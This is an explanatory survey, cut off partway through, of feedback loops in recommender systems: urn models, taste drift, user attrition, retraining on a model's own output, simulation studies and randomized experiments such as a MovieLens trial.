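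Organic use can also help keep equal shares stable. If listeners find a fraction e of their songs by searching, and those songs divide evenly between the groups, the equation doesn't change. The remaining fraction, which users take from recommendations, is the adoption rate. At an adoption rate of 30%, k would have to exceed 3.3 before equal shares became unstable. This only works if the searches are independent of the recommendations, which they aren't when people search for a song because the app made it famous.

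### Estimating k

A steady share of clicks isn't enough to determine k. If A keeps 60% of clicks for a year, the cause may be proportional exposure and a lucky start, or a low k and better songs. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the log while keeping the songs the same.

A company could estimate k by measuring two responses. It could measure how exposure responds to clicks offline, by deleting a random part of A's clicks, retraining a copy of the model and seeing how far A's exposure falls. To measure how clicks respond to exposure, it would have to give randomly chosen songs more exposure on the live service. With both measured in log-odds, k is the product of the two responses. For example, if lowering A's click log-odds by 0.10 lowers its exposure log-odds by 0.15, the first response is 1.5. If raising exposure log-odds by 0.10 raises click log-odds by 0.08, the second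 is 0.8, and k is 1.2.

Ekstrand and Kluver fitted a slope for book recommenders that, like k, relates log-odds to log-odds. But they compared readers with different tastes at one moment, whereas k describes how a group's total exposure responds to its total clicks, so their slope is not an estimate of k. A model could have a low slope across readers and still give too much exposure to whichever group leads overall.

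### Early luck and the Pólya urn

The two-group model has no randomness, so with k = 1 group A keeps exactly 60%. Real clicks arrive one at a time, and chance affects who makes them. The Pólya urn includes this randomness. According to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018), Eggenberger and Pólya introduced it in 1923. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the balls are clicks and the colours are songs, the urn models a service that gives each song exposure in proportion to its past clicks.

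On average, a draw from the urn does not change either colour's share. If red has 6 of 10 balls, its share after the next draw is 7/11 with probability 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4. Its expected share is therefore 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before the draw.

Yet the share of red balls in each urn settles at its own value, which depends largely on the earliest draws. In an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue, the first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points, from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a point. Such an urn is equally likely to end at any share, so in half of these urns one colour ends with at least three quarters of the balls. Chance matters less when an urn starts with more balls. If red leads by 6 balls to 4 at the start, blue still ends with the larger share in about a quarter of urns, but if red leads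 by 60 to 40, blue does so in only about 2%.

Two equally good songs can therefore end up with very different numbers of clicks without any bias in the system. For groups of songs, much of this luck cancels out. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 equally appealing songs, and every song starts with one click. In the long run, clicks are very unequal across songs, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, but each group's share of clicks usually ends within about three percentage points of 50%. A large gap between big groups therefore needs another explanation, such as an unequal start or a bias in the system.

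Mathematicians have also studied the urn with other values of k, under the name "balls-in-bins with feedback". *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) summarizes the results. With k above 1, one side eventually gets every new ball. With k below 1, the shares even out, although for k between 1/2 and 1 one side still ends up permanently ahead, by a margin that becomes negligible as a share of the total. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (2018) shows that if k is above 1 and one side already has more than half of a large number of balls, its share will very probably never fall much below its current level. When k is above 1, early random variation can therefore determine which side wins, but later variation is unlikely to change the outcome.

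### What else a recommendation can change

Recommendations in these models change only the log, but real ones can also change the people who use the service. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* and classified feedback loops by which part of the process the system's decision alters. They simulated each loop on an invented platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. Each user has an interest in the item between 0 and 1. The system estimates the probability that a user will click from how often that user clicked on similar recommendations before, and it recommends the item if that probability is above one half.

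| What the recommendation changes | Name of the loop | Result in the two-group case |
|---|---|---|
| Who stays on the platform | Sampling | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 |
| What users like | Individual | The groups' interests moved to opposite extremes |
| The record of a user's past behaviour | Feature | An error that understated group 2's interest disappeared |
| Which examples enter the training data | Machine learning model | Predictions became accurate quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
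| Whether the user clicks this time | Outcome | Predicted interest settled about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2 |

In the sampling case, group 1's average interest in the item was 0.7, and the other group's was 0.3. Anyone who did not get the recommendation left, and a new user replaced them. The probability that the new user came from group 1 equalled group 1's current share of users. The groups began almost equal in size, so the loop created the gap in representation. The collapse to 89 depends heavily on the assumption that everyone without the recommendation leaves, which is far harsher than real behaviour.

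The feature loop shows that feedback can also repair a bias. Group 2's records initially understated its members' interest by 0.2, but the bias shrank because accurate new clicks gradually replaced the faulty records. In the machine learning model loop, however, the system got new data only about users it had recommended the item to, and it seldom recommended the item to group 2. Its predictions for group 2 eventually improved because random errors in the records pushed a few of those users over the threshold.

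The outcome loop is the hardest to detect from a log. Recommending an item raised the probability that a user would click on it, and not recommending it lowered that probability. The retrained system predicted clicks correctly but misjudged interest, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the error.

Engineers call a loop that strengthens an initial change "positive feedback". Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback can settle, as group A did at 89% in the model with 20% random exposure, although many people assume it always runs out of control. They recommend asking where a loop settles and whether that state is desirable.

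### Recommendations that change tastes

If recommendations change what people like, a gap can widen while the recommendations still match people's preferences. The share ratio would then stay near 1, and a test on recorded data would show no amplification.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled one user whose interest in each item, a number μ that can be positive or negative, changes with use. In their simulations, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. If δ is positive, clicking increases interest. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so the average change is 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ. At μ = −1 it is −0.46δ, so mild interest and mild dislike both tend to grow stronger.

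Two theorems cover an item that the system keeps showing forever. Interest is "weakly degenerate" if it eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later comes back, and "strongly degenerate" if it goes to an extreme and stays there. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of rising when interest is high and some chance of falling when it is low. Even a listener who gets slightly bored with every play meets this condition. Their interest tends to return to the middle, but over unlimited time a very improbable run of responses will push it past any limit. The strong result, which is more informative, requires interest to move outwards on average by more than some fixed amount once it is far from zero. The crucial assumption is therefore that using something makes people want more of it, which may hold for a football team but not for a Christmas song.

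The choice of recommender affects how fast a user's interests drift. In a simulation with 100 items, five of them shown at a time, a system given the user's exact interests caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that had to learn them. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, but they too changed the user's interests eventually. Adding small random errors to the exact predictions sped up the drift, because the system then found items to which the user's interest responded more strongly. Larger errors slowed it again. These effects of randomness conflict with the two-group model, in which random exposure always narrows the gap, because exposure in that model only produces data, whereas here it also changes the person. The best remedies that Jiang and colleagues found were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at a steady rate, which allows the system to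 limit how often it shows any one item.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, raise two objections to this model. It has no systematic rule for choosing what to recommend, and it treats items as independent, so a reaction to one song says nothing about similar songs. Collaborative filtering depends on exactly that information. They therefore analysed a matrix factorization system. If an item's score for the user is s, the predicted probability of a like is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability of recommending an item is proportional to e^(βs), where a higher β favours the top items more strongly. (If the score were the logarithm of a group's click share, β would be the same as k in the two-group model.)

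In this model, a user's real probability of liking an item is always somewhat more extreme than the system's prediction. The difference depends on the item's score and on the user's sensitivity γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the system predicts a probability of 0.73 for an item with a score of 1, but the real probability is 0.85. For an item with a score of −1, it predicts 0.27 and the real probability is 0.15. The system therefore observes more likes than it predicted for the first item and fewer for the second, so it moves both scores further from zero. The real probabilities then become more extreme than the new predictions. At a score of 2, the difference is only half a percentage point, because people with firm opinions have little room to change.

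Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items vary along every dimension, the only equilibrium is unstable and has the system scoring every item at zero. From any other starting point, the user's list of numbers grows in overall size every round. They did not prove how fast it grows, so the drift could be too slow to matter.

The result follows closely from the assumption. The model defines real preferences relative to the system's current predictions, so the predictions can never match them. The model also gives users no tastes of their own to return to, so if the system began with a mistaken idea of someone's preferences, that person would develop roughly those preferences and then exaggerate them. A model in which people partly keep their original tastes could have a stable equilibrium.

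The same paper reports a three-week trial at Facebook with two groups of about 37,000 users who had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. For one group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. These users saw fewer of them, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The trial suggests that the earlier recommendations did not suit these people very well. It doesn't show that the recommendations had changed their tastes, because the researchers measured exposure and engagement but not preferences. To test for a change in taste, a service would have to vary exposure at random and later examine organic use, such as what people search for.

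### Users who leave when a system serves them badly

Group sizes can also change, because people who get poor recommendations may leave the service altogether and supply no more data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process with one equation for each group:

next users = current users × retention rate + new users

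The retention rate falls as the group's average loss rises. Each round, the system trains on whoever is present and minimizes the average loss over all of them.

In the simplest example, the system has to choose one number for everybody. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. With equal groups the best choice is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. The share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss), which here is 37%, and equal numbers of new users join each group. Suppose the +1 group happens to be 1% larger than usual and the −1 group 1% smaller. The system's choice moves to 0.01, which reduces the larger group's loss to 0.98 and increases the smaller group's to 1.02. More of the larger group stays, and after one round each group is about 1.1% from its usual size. While the difference is small, every round multiplies it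 by 3/e, or about 1.10. Equal treatment is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and after any disturbance the system's choice eventually moves all the way to the number one group wants, regardless of the other group's loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for this kind of instability. The equal state is unstable if the amount the groups' losses change when the mix of users changes exceeds a threshold, which is lower when retention is more sensitive to loss. In the example, that amount is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4. If both groups wanted the same number, a change in the mix would not affect anyone's loss, so the loop would not amplify the change.

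Faster departure makes this system more stable because it raises the share of new users. If the retention rate were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay each round and newcomers would make up most of the audience. The difference would then shrink by about a third each round, because equal numbers of newcomers have the same effect as evenly divided random exposure. Faster departure would no longer have this stabilizing effect if new users came through friends who already used the service, as in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues.

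To estimate retention, Hashimoto and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. Some retyped tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English. Participants then said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers put these answers into their equations. For the African-American English group, retention was about 0.70 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that gives extra weight to examples with high losses and needs no group labels.

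This is evidence that accuracy can affect people's willingness to stay, but it is weak evidence about actual departures. The participants stated an intention after a single task, and they did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. A company could measure departures directly by checking, within each group, whether people stay longer when the system predicts their behaviour better. It would also need to know who joins. People who depend on a service, such as the main job site in their industry, may stay even if it serves them badly.

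### Models trained on their own output

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked what happens when a model's output becomes part of its next training set. Some people tag their own photographs, for example, while others let a model do it, and the next version of the model trains on both. They proved that the skew stays within a limit:

maximum amplification = δ × (all new examples / new examples labelled by people)

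Here δ is the largest difference, on average, between the skew of a model's output and the skew of its training data. To see where the formula comes from, suppose a fraction f of the data comes from the model, and its output is always more skewed than its data by δ. If the model's output has an excess skew of B, the data has an excess of fB. The skew stops changing when B = fB + δ, which gives B = δ/(1 − f). The limit is 2δ if half the new examples come from the model, and 5δ if 80% do.

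The same arithmetic applies to a music service on which women artists get 30% of organic plays, and the recommender always gives them ten points less than their share of the log. A test on recorded data would report a gap of ten points. After many rounds of retraining, the outcome depends on the adoption rate:

| Adoption rate | Women's share of recommendations in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% |
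| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% |

The way a model turns probabilities into output has a large effect on δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. A model that always picks the most likely label labels every woman a nurse, so the next training set contains a higher proportion of nurses. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportion the same, but it is less accurate. Its labels would be right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always picking the most likely label. Similarly, a recommender can either always show the song with the highest score or show songs in proportion to their scores.

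Their experiments mostly fit this account. In one, a model labelled photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were female. The first version labelled 90% of these people female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Over the same rounds, the labels for activities with a male majority shifted towards male. In an easier task, recognizing dogs in a collection where half the images showed dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

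In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, the average number of quotation marks in the output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the researchers generated text by searching for the most likely output. This was more than the predicted limit. When they sampled text at random from the model's predictions, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers had estimated δ from the first version of the model, but the theorem requires a δ that holds for every training set the loop might produce. A single measurement at launch can therefore underestimate how much a loop will amplify a bias.

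The theorem also assumes that the model's output does not affect which photographs people take, and that people go on labelling them as before. Recommenders violate the first assumption because their output determines which songs people come across, and they may violate the second if listeners' tastes change. To apply the formula, a service would have to record which plays followed a recommendation, measure the gap between the log and the output after every retraining, and check whether women's share of organic plays was still 30%.

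## Simulations of recommenders retrained on their own results

Researchers use computer simulations to track thousands of items and many individual users through the feedback loop. Most simulations follow the same recipe:

1. Start with a log of past choices, either real or invented.
2. Train a recommender on the log and produce a list for each user.
3. Apply a rule that decides what each simulated user picks.
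4. Add the picks to the log, retrain the recommender and return to step 2.

The recommenders are often standard algorithms that a company could use, but the simulated users are only a few lines of code. The results therefore depend heavily on the rule in step 3.

### Do users become too similar?

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied homogenization, where people's behaviour becomes more alike. Some similarity is harmless, since people with the same tastes should often get the same recommendations. The researchers therefore looked for similarity beyond what people's tastes would justify.

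Their invented world has 100 users, who each pick one item per round, and ten new items arrive every round. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the user would benefit from it. Users know about 98% of this utility in advance. They pick the item with the highest value of

known utility × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the list. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if its known utility is more than 6.3 times as high. These users know their own tastes almost perfectly, yet they mostly take what the system puts at the top.

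Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that ranked them by each user's true utility. They ran every recommender in ten simulated worlds under two training schedules. In one, they trained it once, after 50 rounds, and observed the results for 50 more. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

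To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the overlap between the two histories, as in the earlier example with four listeners. They then subtracted the overlap that the same pair had under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it kept rising for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility generally had more overlap with their nearest neighbour, so some users were harmed more than others.

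This comparison suggests that retraining causes the problem, but the two recommenders also started with different amounts of data. The one trained only once had 50 rounds of data from before any personalized recommendations, while the retrained one started with only ten. Some of the difference in results may come from that smaller amount of starting data.

The result also depends on how researchers choose the pairs. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes, whereas Chaney and colleagues had used the recommender's current estimates of those tastes. The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds. When they paired users by true tastes, matrix factorization and content filtering (which matches users to items by their attributes) made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.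 Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the group ran 400 trials of each recommender, according to *T-RECS* (2021), which describes its simulation software.

A likely reason for the reversal is that a recommender will send the same items to two people if it wrongly estimates that their tastes are similar. A measure selects that pair if it uses the recommender's own estimates, but not if it uses true tastes.

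However, Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, so the recommender's estimates played no part in the pairing. All the ordinary recommenders still made users more alike than the ideal one did, and recommending the most popular items had the largest effect. The evidence that retraining homogenizes the whole population is therefore stronger than the evidence that it homogenizes people with similar tastes.

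### Popularity bias and the smaller group

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. Women were 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender, simulated which recommended films each user would accept, and added those films to the user's record. Simulated users were more likely to accept films near the top of the list. The researchers tested three recommenders, which were a nearest-neighbour method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking and a list of the most popular films the user had not yet seen.

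With all three, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue. Bayesian Personalized Ranking changed most. Mansoury and colleagues also give a general argument for this. If the log has D ratings, each round adds K more, and the recommended films are more popular than those in the log by an average of θ, then the log's average popularity rises by

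Kθ / (D + K)

In this log, K/(D + K) is only 0.6% if each person adds one film per round, so the log changes slowly. The argument depends on θ always being positive. It shows that popularity bias reinforces itself as long as it exists, but it doesn't prove that every recommender has it.

Mansoury and colleagues compared the mix of genres in each person's record with the mix at the start, and found that the loop had changed women's records more than men's in all three cases. Men's and women's records also became much more alike, mainly because women's moved towards the original average for all users, which men's ratings dominated. The researchers attribute this to men's larger share of the data.

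Part of the difference may arise because women started with shorter records, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men. If everyone adds 20 films, the new films make up 12% of the average woman's record and 10% of the average man's, so the same recommendations would change her record more. A simulation that gave both groups records of equal length could separate this effect from the effect of group size. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the simulation changed only users' records, not their underlying tastes. They did not report whether predictions became less accurate for women, so the result shows that women's records were distorted more, but it doesn't show whether an accuracy gap grew.

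Popularity bias can grow even if users ignore rank. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated users who picked one item at random from a list of 30, and ran eight personalized algorithms on four datasets for 50 rounds. Recommendations became more concentrated over time in almost every case. One exception was NeuMF, a neural network, which increased diversity on the smallest dataset.

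They also dealt with a possible flaw in measuring popularity over time. Every round adds ratings, so the average item becomes more popular even if the system has no bias. On Epinions data, random recommendations would add about one rating per item per round, but the popularity of the recommended items rose much faster than that.

The size of these effects may still be unrealistic, because every new rating followed a recommendation. By the end, recommendations had produced about 34% of the ratings in the larger MovieLens dataset and 59% in the Epinions data.

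### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied the adoption rate in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They used two logs in which people can choose the same thing repeatedly. One covers purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 items, which seem to be product categories such as coffee. The other covers 366 Last.fm members and the 9,254 artists they listened to.

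The researchers trained eight recommenders on the early months of each log, then simulated two years, retraining each recommender every month. Each day, every simulated person made as many choices as the real person had made that day. Each list had 20 recommendations. They tested adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. For independent choices, the person picked from a pool that was 40% generally popular items, 40% items the person had often chosen before and 20% random items new to them.

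Barlacchi and colleagues calculated two Gini coefficients. The individual Gini measures how unevenly each person's choices are spread over the items they have used, averaged over all users. The collective Gini measures how unevenly all users' combined choices are spread over the whole catalogue. In both cases, a lower number means more diversity.

On Amazon, the collective Gini generally rose with the adoption rate. The largest increase came from SpectralCF, which uses patterns in the network linking users to items. After two years, the collective Gini was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In one sample of items, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of every other item, including an 86% drop for electrical outlets.

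A test on recorded data could have given early warning of the steepest increases in concentration. In the initial accuracy test on Amazon, the three models with those increases recommended the smallest shares of the catalogue: less than 2% for SpectralCF, or about 25 items, 4% for DCN-V2 and 7% for Bayesian Personalized Ranking. The other five recommended between 39% and 71%. If a system offers everyone nearly the same 25 items and they always accept, their purchases will become concentrated on those items. SpectralCF was also the fifth most accurate of the eight models on Amazon, so a shop would have had little reason to choose it.

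On Amazon, the same three models more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchase histories when adoption went from none to full. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and the collective Gini also changed little and was often highest at intermediate adoption rates. The same algorithm can thus affect one market much more than another. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on user overlap to sparser data, since Last.fm has fewer users and many more items. SpectralCF also recommended a much larger part of the catalogue on Last.fm, 57% in the initial test, which probably also limited the overlap.

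### The diversity paradox

Earlier studies had reported that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied, a pattern researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, if a shop persuades tea drinkers to try coffee and coffee drinkers to buy more of it, the tea drinkers' purchases become more varied while coffee's share of total sales grows.

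Barlacchi and colleagues found this pattern on Amazon with several recommenders when they compared the results after two years at different adoption rates. On Last.fm, individual diversity also rose with adoption, and more sharply. But when they followed each simulation over time, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | After two years | Change |
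|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |

After two years, people who rely heavily on recommendations have more varied consumption than those who don't (0.55 against 0.65), though both groups' consumption is less varied than when they started. Heavier reliance on recommendations affects how varied consumption is but has little effect on how quickly that variety declines.

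The difference in level probably comes from the pool of items people choose from when they ignore the recommender. They already choose many of these items often, so replacing some of those choices with recommendations reduces repetition. People can repeat themselves less without discovering anything new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the number of listeners per artist hardly changed, and people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

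### What happens without a recommender

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what individuals consume. But individual diversity also fell along a similar path at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody saw any recommendations, so the recommender cannot have caused that decline. Its effect is the difference between the curves with and without adoption, and in most cases individual diversity was higher with adoption.

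Something else in the simulation must therefore reduce diversity, and one candidate is the rule for independent choices. It gives each item in a person's pool a utility of

c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + random noise

where c is the person's average number of interactions, G is the person's own Gini coefficient, s is the item's popularity, and λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(utility/τ), where τ reflects how readily the person explores. Since c is the same for every item, it has no effect on the choice. Leaving out the noise and the rarity bonus, the probability is proportional to

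(1 + s)^(G/τ)

The exponent G/τ has the same role as k in the two-group model, where a value above 1 makes a lead grow. For someone with τ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 when G is 0.5 and 1.4 when G is 0.7. As a person's choices become more uneven, G rises and popular items attract that person more strongly, which can make the choices more uneven still. The simulation therefore has a feedback loop even without a recommender. The formula has no term for how much a person likes a particular item, so individual taste enters only through the pool, 40% of which comes from the person's past choices.

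The measure may also contribute, because it covers a person's whole history. Suppose a listener always gives 70% of plays to one artist, 20% to another and 10% to a third. After two plays of different artists, the Gini coefficient is 0. After 100 plays divided 70, 20 and 10, it is 0.4, although the listener's habits haven't changed. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month, with the same number of choices each time, would remove most of this effect.

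The evidence that the recommender was responsible is stronger for collective concentration on Amazon, where higher adoption made concentration rise faster at first. Concentration was 0.71 when the simulated customers chose for themselves and 0.95 when the same customers received recommendations from SpectralCF, so SpectralCF caused the increase within that simulation. The growth in concentration slowed over time, which suggests that the loop was approaching a limit.

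### Light and heavy buyers

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, also found that the effects depend on the choice of recommender. It simulated recommendations using the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. Between no adoption and full adoption, the individual Gini fell by 11% with LightGCN, a network-based model, and by 35% with NeuMF. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories and increased the overlap between users by 110%. NeuMF reduced the overlap by 33% and left collective diversity about the same as without recommendations. NeuMF was also the most accurate model tested, so in this case greater accuracy did not require less variety.

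The researchers then divided customers by how much they had bought before the simulation began. With both models, recommendations made purchases more varied for the heaviest-buying 10% and the middle 80%, but had little effect on the lightest-buying 10%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned too little about light buyers to make useful recommendations. If so, this disparity between users was caused by sparse records, like those that reduced accuracy in tests on recorded data.

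But the Gini coefficient itself could produce the same result. Someone who makes four purchases in four different categories has a coefficient of 0, which no recommender can reduce. Comparing recommendation accuracy for light and heavy buyers would better test whether the system served light buyers worse.

### Creators in a social network

On social media, unlike in shops, people can follow creators, and some creators start with far more connections than others. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users for 30 days. The users post, comment and react with the same probabilities, and choose at random which of the 12 posts in their feed to respond to. No creator is better than another, so differences in exposure come from the ranking method, the network and chance.

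| Ranking of the feed | Posts shown at least once | Creators shown at least once | Gini coefficient for creators' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.5% | 99.6% | 0.32 |
| Most popular first | 1.8% | 29.2% | 0.85 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.1% | nearly 100% | 0.37 |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 74.3% | nearly 100% | 0.73 |

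In the feeds in the last two rows, followed accounts filled up to 60% of the places, and the rest came from the whole network.

When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, more than two thirds of creators got no exposure at all. Early luck determined which creators got the most exposure. The correlation between a post's popularity at two hours old and its later exposure was already 0.98. The creators who got the most exposure were not especially well connected.

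When the feed ranked posts from followed accounts by popularity, nearly every creator reached someone, but the best-connected 5% gained most. Their posts reached a share of users up to 40 percentage points higher than when the feed showed followed accounts' posts in chronological order. A well-connected creator's posts can appear in more people's feeds, so they have more chances to collect early reactions, which raise their ranking. The feed thus amplified an existing gap in connections. Measuring only how many creators got some exposure would not have revealed this.

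Collaborative filtering looks very fair in the table, but a real service probably wouldn't see the same result. Morini and colleagues point out that their simulated users react at random and that posts disappear after 36 hours, so the log never develops the stable popularity differences that collaborative filtering usually learns. The result shows that matching similar users need not concentrate exposure when there are no popular tastes to copy.

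When Morini and colleagues increased the number of users to as many as 10,000, ranking followed accounts by popularity produced results closer to those of ranking everything by popularity. A simulation with 1,000 users may therefore understate how much the followed-accounts ranking concentrates exposure on a large network.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services show people a predicted rating before they watch or buy something, and this can affect the rating they give afterwards. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports experiments in which people watched television programmes and then rated them. Their ratings moved towards the displayed rating, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, explain that companies retrain on users'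 ratings as if they were an independent check on the prediction, although the prediction has already influenced them.

Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated what happens when biased ratings become training data. Over time, predictions became less accurate, and what people consumed became less relevant and less diverse. Larger biases did disproportionately more damage. The effects were worse for less popular items and for items with less distinctive content.

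A simplified calculation suggests why the damage could grow so quickly. Suppose a viewer's true rating of a film is 3 stars, the system displays 4, and the viewer's rating moves a fraction b of the way towards the displayed number. With b = 0.2, the viewer gives 3.2 stars. If the system displays 3.2 next time, a similar viewer gives 3.04, so the error soon disappears. Over all rounds, the errors in the displayed ratings add up to 1/(1 − b) stars. This total is 1.25 stars for b = 0.2, 2 for b = 0.5 and 5 for b = 0.8, and each equal increase in b adds more error than the one before.

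Distorted ratings may affect predictions less for popular items, which already have many ratings. This loop requires people to see a predicted rating before giving their own, so it is less relevant to a feed that shows no predicted ratings and learns from clicks.

### Which assumptions about choice matter most

The most important assumption is what people would do without recommendations. Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation by Aridor and colleagues in which users dislike risk and judge new items by similar ones they have tried. Without recommendations, these users choose items similar to those they know. Recommendations keep each person's consumption from narrowing, but make different people's consumption more alike. If users explored widely on their own, the same recommender could narrow their consumption. Winecoff and colleagues warn against attributing differences between simulations'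 results to any one assumption, because the simulations also differ in their items, rules and measures. The comparison with zero adoption avoids this problem because only the adoption rate changes.

Simulation results also depend on what guides users' choices. Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues (2020), in *Consumption and performance*, found that better items tended to rise to the top when users combined recommendations with popularity, but not when they followed popularity alone. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) found that popularity bias also depends strongly on what users are assumed to like.

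The simulations by Chaney et al. and Mansoury et al. don't let a user choose the same item twice. Every item in a user's record therefore has a count of one, so the individual Gini is always 0 and the simulations can't show a user's choices narrowing to a few repeated items. The restriction also limits concentration across users, because no item can have more picks than there are users. This may be reasonable for films, but people often play the same songs and buy the same coffee repeatedly.

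Attention to rank seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for popularity bias, since Holzleitner and colleagues found that concentration grew when users ignored rank. But their simulated users, like those of Chaney and colleagues, had to pick something in every round. Real users can reject the whole list or close the app, which would slow the feedback loop and might give the system evidence of a mistake.

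Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their choice rule leaves out price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty, and they call for checks against real behaviour. The obvious check is whether the simulation with zero adoption reproduces what people buy without recommendations. The Amazon log can't be used for this, because Amazon was already recommending products when customers made these purchases. Researchers would need data from a group of customers for whom the shop had switched recommendations off.

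## Randomized experiments with recommendations for songs, podcasts, films and shopping

A shop can create a comparison group by hiding its recommendations from randomly chosen customers. The choice must be random because recommenders target people who are already likely to buy or watch the item. Suppose a video service recommends a thriller to 1,000 thriller fans and 12% of them watch it, while only 2% of 1,000 other subscribers do. If 9% of the fans would have watched it anyway, the recommendation accounts for three points of the ten-point gap and the fans' taste for the other seven. To measure the recommendation's effect, a researcher can withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the fans. Both halves have the same tastes on average, so any difference in viewing beyond chance comes from the recommendation. Only those three points can drive a feedback loop, since the rest of the viewing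 would have entered the log without the recommender.

### Seeing a film and hearing that it is good

A recommendation brings a film to someone's attention and also suggests that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on the MovieLens website, which recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into sets of three with similar predictions. They then assigned the films in each set at random:

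- The control film got no special treatment.
- The exposure-only film could appear in a survey, which displayed its title and poster and asked how the user expected to rate it.
- The recommended film could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page.

The experiment followed 1,006 users for about six months in 2021. The survey showed people a film without implying that they would enjoy it. The researchers had to rely on users to report what they had watched, and measured this in two ways. The table covers the sets in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the top picks.

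| Evidence that a user watched the film | Control | Exposure only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user rated it | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter measure, using reported viewing dates | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

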